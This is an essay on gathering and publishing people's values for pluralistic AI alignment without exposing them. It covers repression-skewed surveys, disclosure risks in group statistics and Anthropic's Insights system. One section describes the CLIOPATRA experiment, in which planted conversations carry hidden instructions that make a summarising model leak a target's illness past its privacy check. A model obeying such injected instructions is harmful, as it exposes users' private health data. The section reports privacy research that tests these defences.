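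The effect was probably real but modest, and these data don't show how long it lasted. Still, these readers were acting legally, and most had little reason to expect punishment. Telling an interviewer your opinion of the government leaves a much clearer record than opening an encyclopedia article, so people in a more repressive country would presumably be more careful.

### What a chatbot would learn from safe answers

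Suppose 40% of a country's people oppose its abortion law and half of them hide it. The corpus will show 20% opposition. Increasing the number of interviews from 100 to 10,000 cuts the margin of error from about 8 points to under 1, but the estimate still centres on 20%. A developer who trains a model to reflect local values would then be relying on a precise estimate that is half the true figure. The pharmacist wants a chatbot to give a girl the clinic's address without preaching, but it might preach because people who share the pharmacist's view were afraid to tell the interviewer.

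Answers collected over time can mislead in the same way. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) compared monthly approval ratings of the opposition from a Russian pollster with counts of visible repression from 2020 to 2025. Approval tended to be lower after months with more repression (correlation −0.475). In the paper's model, people who see the state repress activists conclude that the activists were probably harmful. But the same pattern would appear if people had become afraid to praise the opposition to a pollster with ties to the government, and a model trained on the ratings would treat both as a change in values.

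The error could then reinforce itself. *Endogenous Popularity* reports experiments in which information about Putin's popularity changed Russians' support for him, and concludes that the change was genuine. A chatbot that tells millions of users that nearly everyone in their country approves of its leader might therefore increase actual approval. It would also persuade people who hide their views, like Kuran's villagers, that no one else shares them.

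One response is to leave out countries where honest answers are dangerous. But a developer with no data from Iran still has to decide how a chatbot should answer Iranians, and would probably use the views of Americans or exiles instead. The Human Rights Measurement Initiative, which surveys human rights practitioners, has a similar problem. Titova and colleagues report that it relies more on respondents abroad for some closed countries and has no ratings for Russia or Iran. Excluding Iranians does silence them a second time, as critics object, but including answers they gave out of fear wouldn't represent their views either, because it would attribute the government's opinions to them.

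A collector could leave out dangerous questions instead of excluding whole countries. Most Iranians can presumably say without risk how a chatbot should talk to someone who is grieving. For dangerous subjects, researchers could use list experiments or randomised response, in which chance partly determines each person's answer, and accept a rough national figure. Asking about such subjects can still be worthwhile even in Iran, where the research group GAMAAN asks people which political system they would prefer and whether they support protesters.

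Dropping questions could let a government remove a subject from the data by punishing people who discuss it. The developer would have to record the missing answers as unknown and make sure the model didn't replace them with the official view, which is likely to be the most common one in the country's published text.

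## Which kinds of alignment work need records of individuals?

A developer who can't be sure of getting honest answers, or of keeping them safe, has good reason to collect only what the work requires. For example, someone has to collect the pharmacist's wish that a chatbot give out the clinic's address, or no developer will know about it. The developer can decide separately whether to link that wish to her age, her religion and her other answers, and whether to keep the linked record once the analysis is finished. If the record is kept, thieves, courts or buyers could later obtain it.

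### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to respect disagreement when a user asks a question such as whether 16-year-olds should vote.

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents every reasonable answer. (The "Overton window" is the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable.)
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers from a viewpoint that someone has chosen, such as a philosophy, a culture or one user's values.
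- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as some population does. If 30% of a country favours voting at 16, so do 30% of the model's replies.

Overton pluralism can be implemented with aggregate data. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers, and keeping those with some minimum level of support, which requires only a list of answers and the percentage of people who gave each. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give several perspectives at once, so the method doesn't need a separate model for each community either.

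Distributional pluralism aims to match the percentage of people who give each answer, so it too can use percentages instead of individual records. The roadmap's test compared models' answers with national survey results. Before alignment training, the distance between Americans' answers and those of the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 was 0.37, where 0 means identical percentages. After training it was 0.53, and most other models also moved further away. The researchers could see that alignment training narrowed the range of answers without looking at any individual's record.

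National percentages can hide errors about groups within a country. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two equal groups, one in which 80% choose an answer and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall 50%. Separate percentages for each group would expose the error, and these are also aggregates. But each further division by age, sex or religion leaves fewer people in each group.

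The data needed for steerable pluralism depend on the viewpoint the model is meant to reflect. Books can describe a philosophy and surveys can describe a country's views, but a chatbot can adapt to one user's values only if it has some information about that user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts such personalisation as steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate field, because a system that predicts one user well may still represent the population badly. Their main classification covers 29 studies that aim to represent whole populations, countries or subgroups. Much work on pluralistic alignment therefore has a target that group statistics can describe.

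### Writing principles and mapping values

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, an online discussion tool, to vote on one another's statements, and they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation. The researchers turned the most widely accepted ones into a "constitution", a list of principles, and trained a model to follow it.

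The finished constitution contains no personal data. Ranking the statements by total votes would have required only a tally for each, but then a large group could outvote a small one every time. To prevent this, the researchers used software to sort people who voted alike into opinion groups, which came out at 708 and 386 members. They then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

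score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Suppose group A has two thirds of the participants and group B has the rest. One statement has 70% support in both groups, and another has 90% in A and 30% in B. Each has 70% support overall, but multiplying the two groups' support gives the first a score of 0.49 and the second a score of 0.27.

The software can form these groups only if it can tell which votes came from the same person. It doesn't need anyone's name, age or religion. Once the groups exist, the researchers can discard the individual votes and keep the counts for each group.

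*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring reduces this problem for the smaller of the two groups, but a view held by only 30 people would have disappeared into one of them.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried a method called Moral Graph Elicitation on 500 Americans. A chatbot asked each participant how an AI should answer a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It then asked what they would pay attention to, sometimes requested a story from their own life, and summarized the answers as a "values card". Participants then read short stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two cards.

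To find the winning values, they used PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. An arrow raises a card's rank more if the card at the other end also ranks highly. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

The interviews are extremely sensitive, but the graph needs only the cards and the votes for each arrow, with no link between a person's card and their votes. Testing the method required personal information about people who wrote the cards. To see whether values from people with relevant experience would rank highest, the researchers followed a card called "Informed Autonomy", which they classed as an expert value because its author had considered having an abortion. PageRank doesn't use that fact, so evaluating a method can require a far more dangerous link between records than running it does.

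### Learning from comparisons

When developers train a chatbot on people's choices between answers, they often use those choices to build a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Developers can build the reward model without knowing who made each choice. They may want a code for each rater so that they can catch careless raters, but they can delete the codes after checking.

Pooling everyone's choices can hide disagreement, but preserving that disagreement doesn't require records of individuals. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 Americans and Germans rate chatbot answers to gender-related requests. Each answer had about three raters, who disagreed in 85% of cases. Training on every rating reduced the models' toxicity by roughly 53% more than training on the majority rating.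 The team had to store each answer's ratings separately, but didn't need to know which ratings of different answers came from the same person.

Comparisons don't reveal people's reasons. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines the instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote for an ideal AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included.

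Researchers could label such texts by theme, keep the labels and delete the texts, but then nobody could check who was right when labellers disagreed. Two people labelling the same sample agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

### How much a short profile keeps

Some projects try to predict how each person would judge something new. Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap describes a "jury", in which a program models each juror separately, then averages their scores or gives more weight to the least satisfied. If the jurors have already rated an answer, an unlinked list of their scores is enough for either calculation. The program needs linked records only to predict their scores for answers they haven't seen.

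It may not need all of each record. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), one language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a short description of the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers measured how much it reduced the second model's loss, a measure of prediction error:

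information kept = (loss with nothing − loss with profile) ÷ (loss with nothing − loss with the person's own ratings)

On the four largest datasets, the profiles kept over 70% of the reduction in loss that came from seeing someone's actual ratings. If the ratings cut the loss by 0.10, the profile cut it by more than 0.07. (This doesn't mean that 70% of the predictions were right.) Profiles also contained more useful information than demographics in four of the five datasets that had both. The exception was a survey of Americans' political opinions, where people's stated political affiliation was already highly predictive. One of the four largest datasets had no human raters. The researchers instead treated each of its listed values, rights and duties as a rater, which makes the evidence about people a little weaker.

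The holder of such a profile could delete the ratings behind it. This would improve privacy only modestly, because a paragraph that preserves most of what predicts a person's judgements is also what a campaign would want. The researchers acknowledge this risk and suggest that people might write their own profiles and so decide what to reveal.

Their other suggestion protects people better. They sorted raters into a few clusters and gave each cluster one shared description. On the political survey and on a dataset about toxic language, eight clusters predicted ratings about as well as individual profiles did. Knowing which of the eight clusters someone belongs to gives at most three bits of identifying information on average, far short of the 33 needed to single out anyone alive. It can still reveal their politics, because one of the survey's clusters consisted almost entirely of conservatives.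 Clusters worked less well for hate speech. The researchers also needed each person's ratings linked together to find the clusters, so they chose datasets with rater codes.

### Adapting to one user

The most direct test of personalised alignment is *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026), which gave models the values of real people. The study picked 152 people with very different priorities from 959 Americans who had completed a 57-item questionnaire measuring 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and caring for others. The models then gave advice on invented dilemmas in which values conflict.

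For each dilemma, a program rated every value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplied that rating by the value's importance to the user. The two values with the highest products guided the answer. A second language model rated each answer for the values it expressed, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's priorities.

| What the model had | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
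|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Demographics | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| The most relevant values | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| The most relevant values, plus extra training for each value | 0.52 | – |

Demographics were almost useless, and a few well-chosen values worked better than the whole profile. But people may barely notice the benefit. When human readers rated how strongly answers expressed the two chosen values, the average rose only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. The readers compared untrained versions, so extra training might make the difference bigger. The study measured whether answers matched users' values, and didn't test whether users found the advice more helpful.

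A reward model doesn't need its raters' records after training, but this method needs the user's profile for every answer. Poole and Jahanbakhsh call such profiles sensitive personal data and warn that the same information could help someone persuade the user. They did not release the raw profiles because the participants' consent didn't allow it. They did release the dilemmas, prompts and code, so other researchers can test the method on their own volunteers but can't repeat the original analysis exactly.

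### Auditing whose views a model serves

An auditor asks people to rate a finished model and compares the ratings across groups. The auditor needs to know which group each rating came from, but can publish just the average for each group.

Averages can't show whether the same people are dissatisfied each time. Suppose 20% of users dislike a chatbot's answers on each of five subjects. Each user might dislike the answers on exactly one subject, or the same fifth of users might dislike the answers on all five, which is much less fair. Telling these cases apart requires linking each person's answers across subjects, but participants could do this themselves by counting the subjects on which they disliked the answers and reporting only that number, from 0 to 5.

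The table gives the least data that each use seems to need.

| Use | What to collect | What to link for each person | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing public principles | Votes on statements | Votes, while forming opinion groups | Counts for each group |
| Building a moral graph | Interviews and judgements of which value is wiser | Nothing | Values cards and votes for each arrow |
| Training a reward model | Choices between answers | Nothing | Separate choices, without rater codes |
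| Matching a population's spread of opinion | Survey answers | Each answer to a group, if groups matter | Percentages for each group |
| Predicting individuals' judgements | Many ratings from each person | All the ratings | Cluster descriptions, or the trained model |
| Adapting to one user | That user's values | All of them | The profile, for as long as the user wants the service |
| Auditing whose views a model serves | Ratings of the model | Ratings to a group, and to one another | Results for each group, and the number of repeated losers |

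### What separate totals lose

These minimums assume that the collector knows in advance what it wants to find out. The best argument for keeping individual records is that collectors often don't. Suppose two towns of 100 people vote on two proposals:

1. A chatbot should give a clinic's address without moral comment.
2. A chatbot should mention religious teaching when it gives advice about marriage.

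| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with both | 0 | 25 |
| Agree only with the first | 50 | 25 |
| Agree only with the second | 50 | 25 |
| Agree with neither | 0 | 25 |
| **Total for the first proposal** | **50** | **50** |
| **Total for the second proposal** | **50** | **50** |

A developer might offer a secular setting that follows only the first proposal and a religious one that follows only the second. Everybody in Town A would find a setting that suits them, but half the people in Town B would not. The developer can't work out which town it is serving from the separate totals, because they are identical in both.

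For two yes-or-no questions, the developer can keep counts of the four possible answer combinations instead of individual records. Twenty such questions have 1,048,576 possible combinations, so a full table would contain mostly ones and zeros and would amount to the individual records in another form. Counting answers for each pair of questions would take only 190 small tables, but those can miss patterns that involve three or more answers.

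Outsiders also can't check a summary without the data behind it, and they have reason to check, because AI companies have a commercial interest in what the public is found to want. Huang and colleagues made many debatable choices, including writing 21 statements to start the discussion, removing others, and setting the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They published their code and the votes, without names, so anyone can move the cut-off and see which principles drop out. Hitzig and colleagues likewise released all of CoVal's criteria, partly so that others could try better ways of combining them.

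*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues for a model adapted to each user. In its example, one user prefers a formal style, another a casual one and a third technical language, and all three lose out when training merges their preferences. The complaint is fair, but a chatbot can write more formally to someone without data on their views about abortion.

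The arguments about hidden combinations and checking are strong reasons to link answers and let someone independent examine them, but weaker reasons to publish the records or keep them for decades. An auditor could work with the linked votes under supervision for a year, after which the collector would delete them. If a new question came up later, the developer could survey new people, which would cost more but provide more recent opinions.

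### Keeping the profile on the user's device

Personalisation is the only use in the table that needs a lasting profile of a known person, and that profile could stay on the user's phone. For each answer, Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method needs only the two most relevant values, plus up to two relevant ones that the user considers unimportant. The phone could store all 19 value scores and send only those few, although the researchers didn't build such a system. A company that logged the requests under one account would still gradually learn most of the profile.

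In another design, *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) has a server draft the text and the user's device modify it. *From Volume to Value* (2026) builds a compact memory of the user on the device instead of training a separate set of weights for each person. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) reduces what a system stores about each user to a code of eight numbers, but warns that the codes and the user's history still need protection.

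Choosing what to send is hard because the facts a person shares can reveal the ones they withhold. *Profile-DP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who shares the job title "cultural project manager" but withholds a work history in European cultural projects. Deleting the work history achieves little if the job title remains. The paper's software runs on the user's side and replaces withheld facts with randomly chosen broad categories. It can also blur shared facts that would reveal the withheld ones. In tests, one version preserved 89% of the facts users were willing to share, and measured disclosure of protected facts never exceeded 35%. The software's mathematical guarantee doesn't cover what the shared facts reveal by themselves.

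If profiles stayed on phones, nobody could search a central file for every pharmacist who secretly opposes the abortion law. A thief would have to break into phones one by one. An official who already suspected a particular pharmacist could still demand her profile, and the company's copies of her conversations might show that the chatbot had been treating her as a lapsed Catholic. The developer would learn nothing about public opinion from profiles it never sees, so it would still have to survey people to write principles or audit a model.

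## Do group summaries protect the people behind them?

A developer who surveys people to write principles or audit a model can usually delete the individual answers and keep only aggregates, such as counts and short descriptions of groups. Aggregates are much safer to publish than interviews. But readers can sometimes work out one person's answer by comparing several counts, and even a figure that exposes no individual can put a whole village at risk.

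### How a total exposes one person

Suppose a collector publishes two counts from the pharmacist's province. Of the 41 pharmacists who took the interview, 17 oppose the abortion law. Of the 40 who work in towns of more than 5,000 people, 16 oppose it. Subtracting the second count from the first shows that the one remaining pharmacist, who works in a smaller town, opposes the law, even though each count looks harmless by itself. If hers is the only small-town pharmacy in the province, everybody in the valley can work out what she thinks.

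Statisticians call this differencing, and it can happen by accident. In an example from sdcTools' *Frequency tables*, a handbook chapter for statistical offices, one table counts people who work under 20 hours a week and another counts those who work under 25. The first includes six men and the second seven, so exactly one man works between 20 and 24 hours. A values survey that changed its age bands from one year's report to the next could expose someone in the same way.

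Statistical offices often withhold small counts, but readers can work out a single missing count from the total and the other counts. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a group of 100 conversations in which 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium. The remaining conversation must have shown high frustration, even if the company withheld that category. The usual remedy is to withhold a second, harmless count, so that readers can't find the first by subtraction.

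A count can also expose people if everyone in a group gives the same answer. In another of the handbook's examples, all six married people in an area work full time, so anyone who knows that a neighbour is married can tell from the count that the neighbour works full time. Five of the six divorced people also work full time, so the sixth can tell that the other five do.

Elections show how often this happens with real political choices. In most American states, anyone can look up who voted and where. If everyone in a reporting area chose the same candidate, their votes are no longer secret. *Privacy Violations in Election Results* (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2023) counted the people exposed this way in Maricopa County, Arizona, where 2,089,563 people voted in 2020.

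| How officials report the results | Voters with at least one exposed choice |
|---|---|
| By precinct | 19 |
| By precinct and voting method (the county's practice) | 1,088 |
| Each ballot separately | 3,492 |

Even the last figure is only 0.17% of voters, and most of them had cast unusual types of ballot that officials report separately. Finer divisions expose more people because small groups are more likely to be unanimous. If 70% of people favour one candidate, 30% favour the other, and they choose independently, the chance that all *N* members of a group agree is:

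0.7ᴺ + 0.3ᴺ

A group summary exposes each member's view when everyone in the group agrees. If each member independently has a 70% chance of holding a view, the chance that all of them hold it is 17% for a group of five and about 0.04% for a group of 22. A minimum group size of a few dozen therefore prevents nearly all of these exposures in such groups. It protects members of a close-knit congregation less well, because they may all agree whatever the group's size.

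Surveys give some extra protection because most people don't take part. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) notes that a sample is often less than 1% of the population, so a reader who finds a count of one usually can't tell whether it refers to the person they have in mind. This protection disappears if the reader knows the person took part. The pharmacist's colleagues might well know this if their professional body had sent them all the same survey link.

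### Rebuilding records from many tables

A reader with enough overlapping counts can sometimes reconstruct every person's record. Suppose three people live on a street. One table lists two females and one male, another lists two adults and one child, and a third lists one adult female. The other female must be the child, so the male must be an adult.

The US Census Bureau tested whether its summaries of the 2010 census protected individuals. It had published more than 150 billion figures, or almost 500 for each resident. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to rebuild records of people's block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity. For 97 million people, they could verify from published figures alone that the rebuilt records exactly matched the file behind the tables. The bureau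 had swapped some households' locations in that file to protect them, so a few of the records were deliberately wrong. For the 3.4 million of these people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block, an attacker could infer their answers with 95% accuracy.

Muralidhar (2022) disputed the bureau's earlier and larger claims in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objecting that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each would attach different identities to the records. The verified matches seem to resolve this objection for the 97 million, but not for the rest of the population.

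A values survey has far fewer participants but might publish many tables. Twenty yes-or-no questions make 190 pairs, and a table for each pair has four counts. Publishing those tables for 50 different groups would release 38,000 counts, or 38 per person if 1,000 people took part. Many of the counts would overlap, so they might not be enough to recover anyone's answers, but the collector should test whether they are before publishing them.

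### Summaries written in words

Developers also summarize conversations in words, which can leak information more directly. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 synthetic chats, then sorted the chats by topic. When the group summaries quoted sample chats, they leaked at least one planted string for 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Mehta then published summaries only for groups of at least 25 chats and removed anything that looked like an identifier, and the leaks fell to zero.

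That result is partly due to the test's design, since the filter included patterns that matched the planted strings. A filter that looks for email addresses would not remove "I run the only pharmacy in a valley town". The minimum group size also cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. In a values survey, the groups removed would be those with unusual views.

### How Anthropic Insights works

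Anthropic built a more elaborate system to find out what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced it under that name, and the company now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user is working on. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
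2. Software tallies the multiple-choice answers and groups the written answers by similarity of meaning.
3. The system drops any group that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. Claude writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, again leaving out private details.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

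The analyst sees only the descriptions and the counts. Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final groups. They offered no mathematical guarantee, because such guarantees are hard to apply to free text. Instead, they relied on several imperfect layers of protection, so that one could correct for another's failures. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, and a collector could use the same steps on interviews about values by changing the questions.

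In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported on a pilot in which outsiders designed studies for the system. The participants were a team at Stanford University, another at the University of Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic ran the analyses on its own servers and shared only the aggregates, which it later published. Before sharing the aggregates, its staff reviewed every group and edited or withheld less than 5%, mainly descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

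The aggregates were detailed enough for research. For example, the Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved people handing Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. But nobody could read the conversations behind a suspicious result, so mistakes were hard to catch. Some questions that had worked well when the researchers tested them on public chats gave misleading categories with Claude's users.

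Claude tends to answer a question even when the conversation contains no evidence for an answer. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic's guidance, Claude is studying people's attitudes to running and decides that someone dislikes it because they asked for book recommendations. A study of attitudes to the government could go wrong in the same way and describe people who complained about a tax form as a group of dissidents.

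### Two weeks of trying to identify users

Before publishing the results, Anthropic asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to attack them. The researchers had two weeks, the list of risks Anthropic wanted to guard against, and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available if needed. Anthropic's current standard draws on the European and British anonymisation tests and assumes that an attacker has the best AI models available.

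The Imperial researchers did not identify any user or find any breach of the standard. They linked one group to a popular open-source software project because the group's description repeated distinctive wording from the tool. The link did not expose any person or organisation, since many unrelated people use the tool. Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum group size substantially and make descriptions less likely to repeat such wording.

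This is good evidence that a reader can't easily identify people from these particular summaries. But the researchers worked with finished results, so the audit couldn't show what would have happened if someone had tampered with the conversations beforehand.

### Planted conversations

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested that kind of tampering in *CLIOPATRA*. They built a local copy of Anthropic's system from the published description, filled it with public chats, and added synthetic medical chats as targets. They didn't attack the live system or real users.

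The attacker in the experiment knows a few facts about the target, such as age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the target's illness. The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's, hoping the system will group them all together. A group that contains only one real patient then looks large enough to publish. The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions for the model that writes the summary to include the illness.

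The attacker could extract the illness in up to 65% of cases and was almost always right. The success rate depended heavily on which models ran the copy and how many chats it analysed. Each row below covers 100 targets.

| Models running the copy | Symptoms the attacker knew | Chats analysed | Targets whose illness the attacker named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1 | 1,000 | 65% |
| Claude | 1 | 1,000 | 17% |
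| Claude | 5 | 1,000 | 26% |
| Claude | 5 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Claude | 5 | 100,000 | 2% |

Someone who guessed every target's illness from their age, gender and one symptom would have been right 22% of the time, which is more often than the attack named an illness in the second row. But a guesser wouldn't know which guesses were right, whereas the attacker named an illness only when a summary revealed it, and so could be nearly certain it was correct.

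The system's final check was no help. Annamalai and colleagues gave the model that does the checking 163 group descriptions from which the attack had extracted an illness, and it flagged none of them. It gave more than half the best possible privacy rating, reasoning that they contained no names or places and that age and gender are common details. (Urania, a similar system with a mathematical privacy guarantee, resisted the attack better.)

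### Is the attack practical?

Anthropic thinks an outsider could plant conversations, but that the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". It announces the dates a study covers only afterwards, so the outsider wouldn't know when to plant them or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would then have to be picked in random sampling, end up in the right group and get past human reviewers. Anthropic also considered the risk of a dishonest researcher, but researchers can't run the system themselves, and staff check their questions.

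Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not rule out their attack. Outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design and plant conversations to suit it. Anyone can read the results now that Anthropic publishes the summaries. Anthropic discusses people who plant conversations and dishonest researchers separately, and doesn't consider one person doing both. Random sampling might force an attacker to plant millions of conversations, but Annamalai's team cites an Anthropic report on misuse as evidence that malicious users already operate on that scale. The team also argues that a privacy audit should assume a stronger attacker than the one that seems most likely today.

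Sampling also protects users, and an attacker can't overcome this by planting more conversations. In all of these experiments, the target's chat was among those analysed, but a real study might sample only one conversation in 1,000. If the attack works on 2% of included targets, its chance of success against a particular user is then one in 50,000. Ted, a privacy consultant, criticises Anthropic for trusting improvised protections in *Research highlight*, a blog post from before the August release, but also suggests that sampling and not publishing the data may have kept the real risk low. Anthropic has since published some of the data. A particular user still seems to have faced little danger in these studies, but Anthropic's critics are right that the summarising process doesn't guarantee this.

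A values survey would lose much of the protection that sampling provides, because the collector would presumably analyse every interview. Participants would also know the questions and roughly when the study took place. Anthropic's survey of 80,508 Claude users was not much smaller than the largest test, in which the attack worked on two targets in 100. However, an attacker would have to pose as dozens of participants. That would be difficult if the collector invited people individually and checked their identities, but easier if anyone with an account could take part.

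### Publishing summaries of values

A collector can prevent most accidental exposure by choosing the groups before seeing the answers, setting a high minimum group size, and paraphrasing people instead of quoting them. It must also compare each new table with everything it has already published.

Group summaries are hardest to make safe when the same people are surveyed repeatedly. Suppose the collector has published that 431 of 1,212 people want a chatbot to give out the clinic's address. The pharmacist then asks the collector to delete her interview, and the next version of the report has 430 of 1,211. Anyone who knows she withdrew can work out that she said yes. If the collector updates the count each time someone leaves, people who use their right to deletion risk exposing their answers, so it should wait until many people have joined or left before publishing a new count.

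Anthropic says attackers gain little by combining its Insights studies because each study uses a new random sample. It says it would reconsider if it began following the same users over time, which the terms for its interviews already allow. If it published counts from such work, it would need stricter checks than it used in the pilot.

Careful publication does not protect the original interviews from a thief or a court order. Anthropic kept the conversations behind the pilot on its own servers. When it uses the system to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. That is a reasonable way to catch spammers, but it means the company can use the same kind of data to produce anonymous summaries for researchers and to identify suspects for its safety team. To protect participants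 from whoever controls the company later, a values collector would have to delete the interviews once it had checked the summaries.

### When a true total harms a group

After Zimbabwe's election in March 2008, officials posted the results outside each polling station. Posting local results makes a national count harder to falsify, but these results also showed the ruling party, ZANU-PF, where people had voted for the opposition. Human Rights Watch's *Patterns of Violence* found that the party used the results to target those areas "with little difficulty". The Irish Times' *Zanu-PF gangs beat opposition voters to teach them a lesson* reported that armed gangs used them to pick out villages.

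The party held "re-education" meetings in areas where it believed it had done badly. At one, in Chiweshe on 5 May, its supporters beat more than 70 people, and six men died. They had brought a list of about 20 opposition activists, and they beat the people on it until they named others. The attackers could use vote totals to choose an area and violence to get names once they were there, so they didn't need to know how any individual had voted.

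Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court asks Centre to examine introduction of totalisers* reports that on 1 September 2026 India's Supreme Court asked the government to examine a remedy for a similar danger: machines called totalisers, which would combine the counts from several polling stations so that nobody could single out and punish the voters at one of them. LiveLaw's *Why Can't Totalizer Method Be Used To Count Votes* reports that a government-appointed expert committee did not support the idea, and that a group of ministers and most political parties opposed it.

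A summary of values could guide a hostile government in the same way, even between elections and on individual issues. Raising the minimum group size wouldn't help, because a count based on 5,000 people is a more reliable sign of dissent than one based on 50. Asking each participant for consent wouldn't help either. If 60 of a congregation's 200 members take the interview and nearly all of them oppose the government, the other 140 will come under suspicion too.

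Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged this risk to groups in 2024, and their system did not support analysis by location. But it did compare languages, and a language can identify a people almost as well as a location can, so a report on what Uyghur speakers ask a chatbot would be a report on Uyghurs. Anthropic's current standard treats it as a privacy harm to reveal something about a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation. It leaves the risks to larger groups for staff to consider when they approve a study.

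Withholding local figures also has a downside, because residents who want a clinic in their district could use the figures to argue for one. But a developer deciding how a chatbot should answer questions about clinics will rarely need opinions by district, so it can usually avoid asking people which district they live in.

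## What can mathematical and cryptographic privacy methods guarantee?

High minimum group sizes and careful paraphrasing make a summary safer to publish, but nobody can say by how much. Differential privacy quantifies the protection by mathematically limiting how much any one person's data can change what a collector publishes.

The method depends on chance. Suppose a collector adds a small random number to a count before publishing it. If the pharmacist had given the opposite answer, the true count would have been one higher or lower, but the published figure could easily have come out the same. To state this precisely, let M be the whole procedure, including the noise, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's answers. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

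Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. A smaller epsilon means more protection and more noise. At zero, the results couldn't depend on anybody's answers, so they would be useless.

Under this limit, even if an official already knows every participant's answer except the pharmacist's, the published results can multiply the official's odds that she opposes the abortion law by at most e^ε.

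| Epsilon | Odds multiply by at most | Official who was 50% sure | Official who was 1% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

These are worst cases, and a real official would usually learn less. Still, an epsilon of 10 guarantees very little, even if the noise stops many attacks in practice. Many systems also use a looser definition with a second number, delta, which is roughly the chance that the limit fails. Designers set delta very low, for example at one in a million.

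Two properties make differential privacy useful. Epsilons add up across releases, so two releases with epsilons of 1 and 2 have a combined epsilon of at most 3. And no later analysis of the published results can weaken the guarantee unless the analyst also has the original data. So if the noise was added correctly, the guarantee still holds as AI improves, even though better AI can identify people from interviews that software redacted years ago.

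### Noise on the participant's side

The pharmacist doesn't have to trust the collector if she adds the noise herself. Stanley Warner proposed a way to do this in 1965, long before anyone had defined differential privacy. It is called randomised response, and one version works like this:

1. The interviewer asks whether she opposes the abortion law.
2. She tosses two coins where the interviewer can't see them.
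3. If both land heads, which happens a quarter of the time, she gives the opposite of her true answer. Otherwise she tells the truth.

An opponent of the law says "yes" 75% of the time, and a supporter says it 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

The collector can still estimate how many people oppose the law. Let π be the true share of opponents and λ the share who say "yes":

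λ = 0.75π + 0.25(1 − π) = 0.25 + 0.5π

Solving for π gives the estimator:

estimated π = 2λ − 0.5

If 4,500 of 10,000 people say "yes", λ is 0.45 and the estimate is 40%. Because the formula doubles λ, it also doubles any random error in λ:

standard error = 2 × √(λ(1 − λ) ÷ n)

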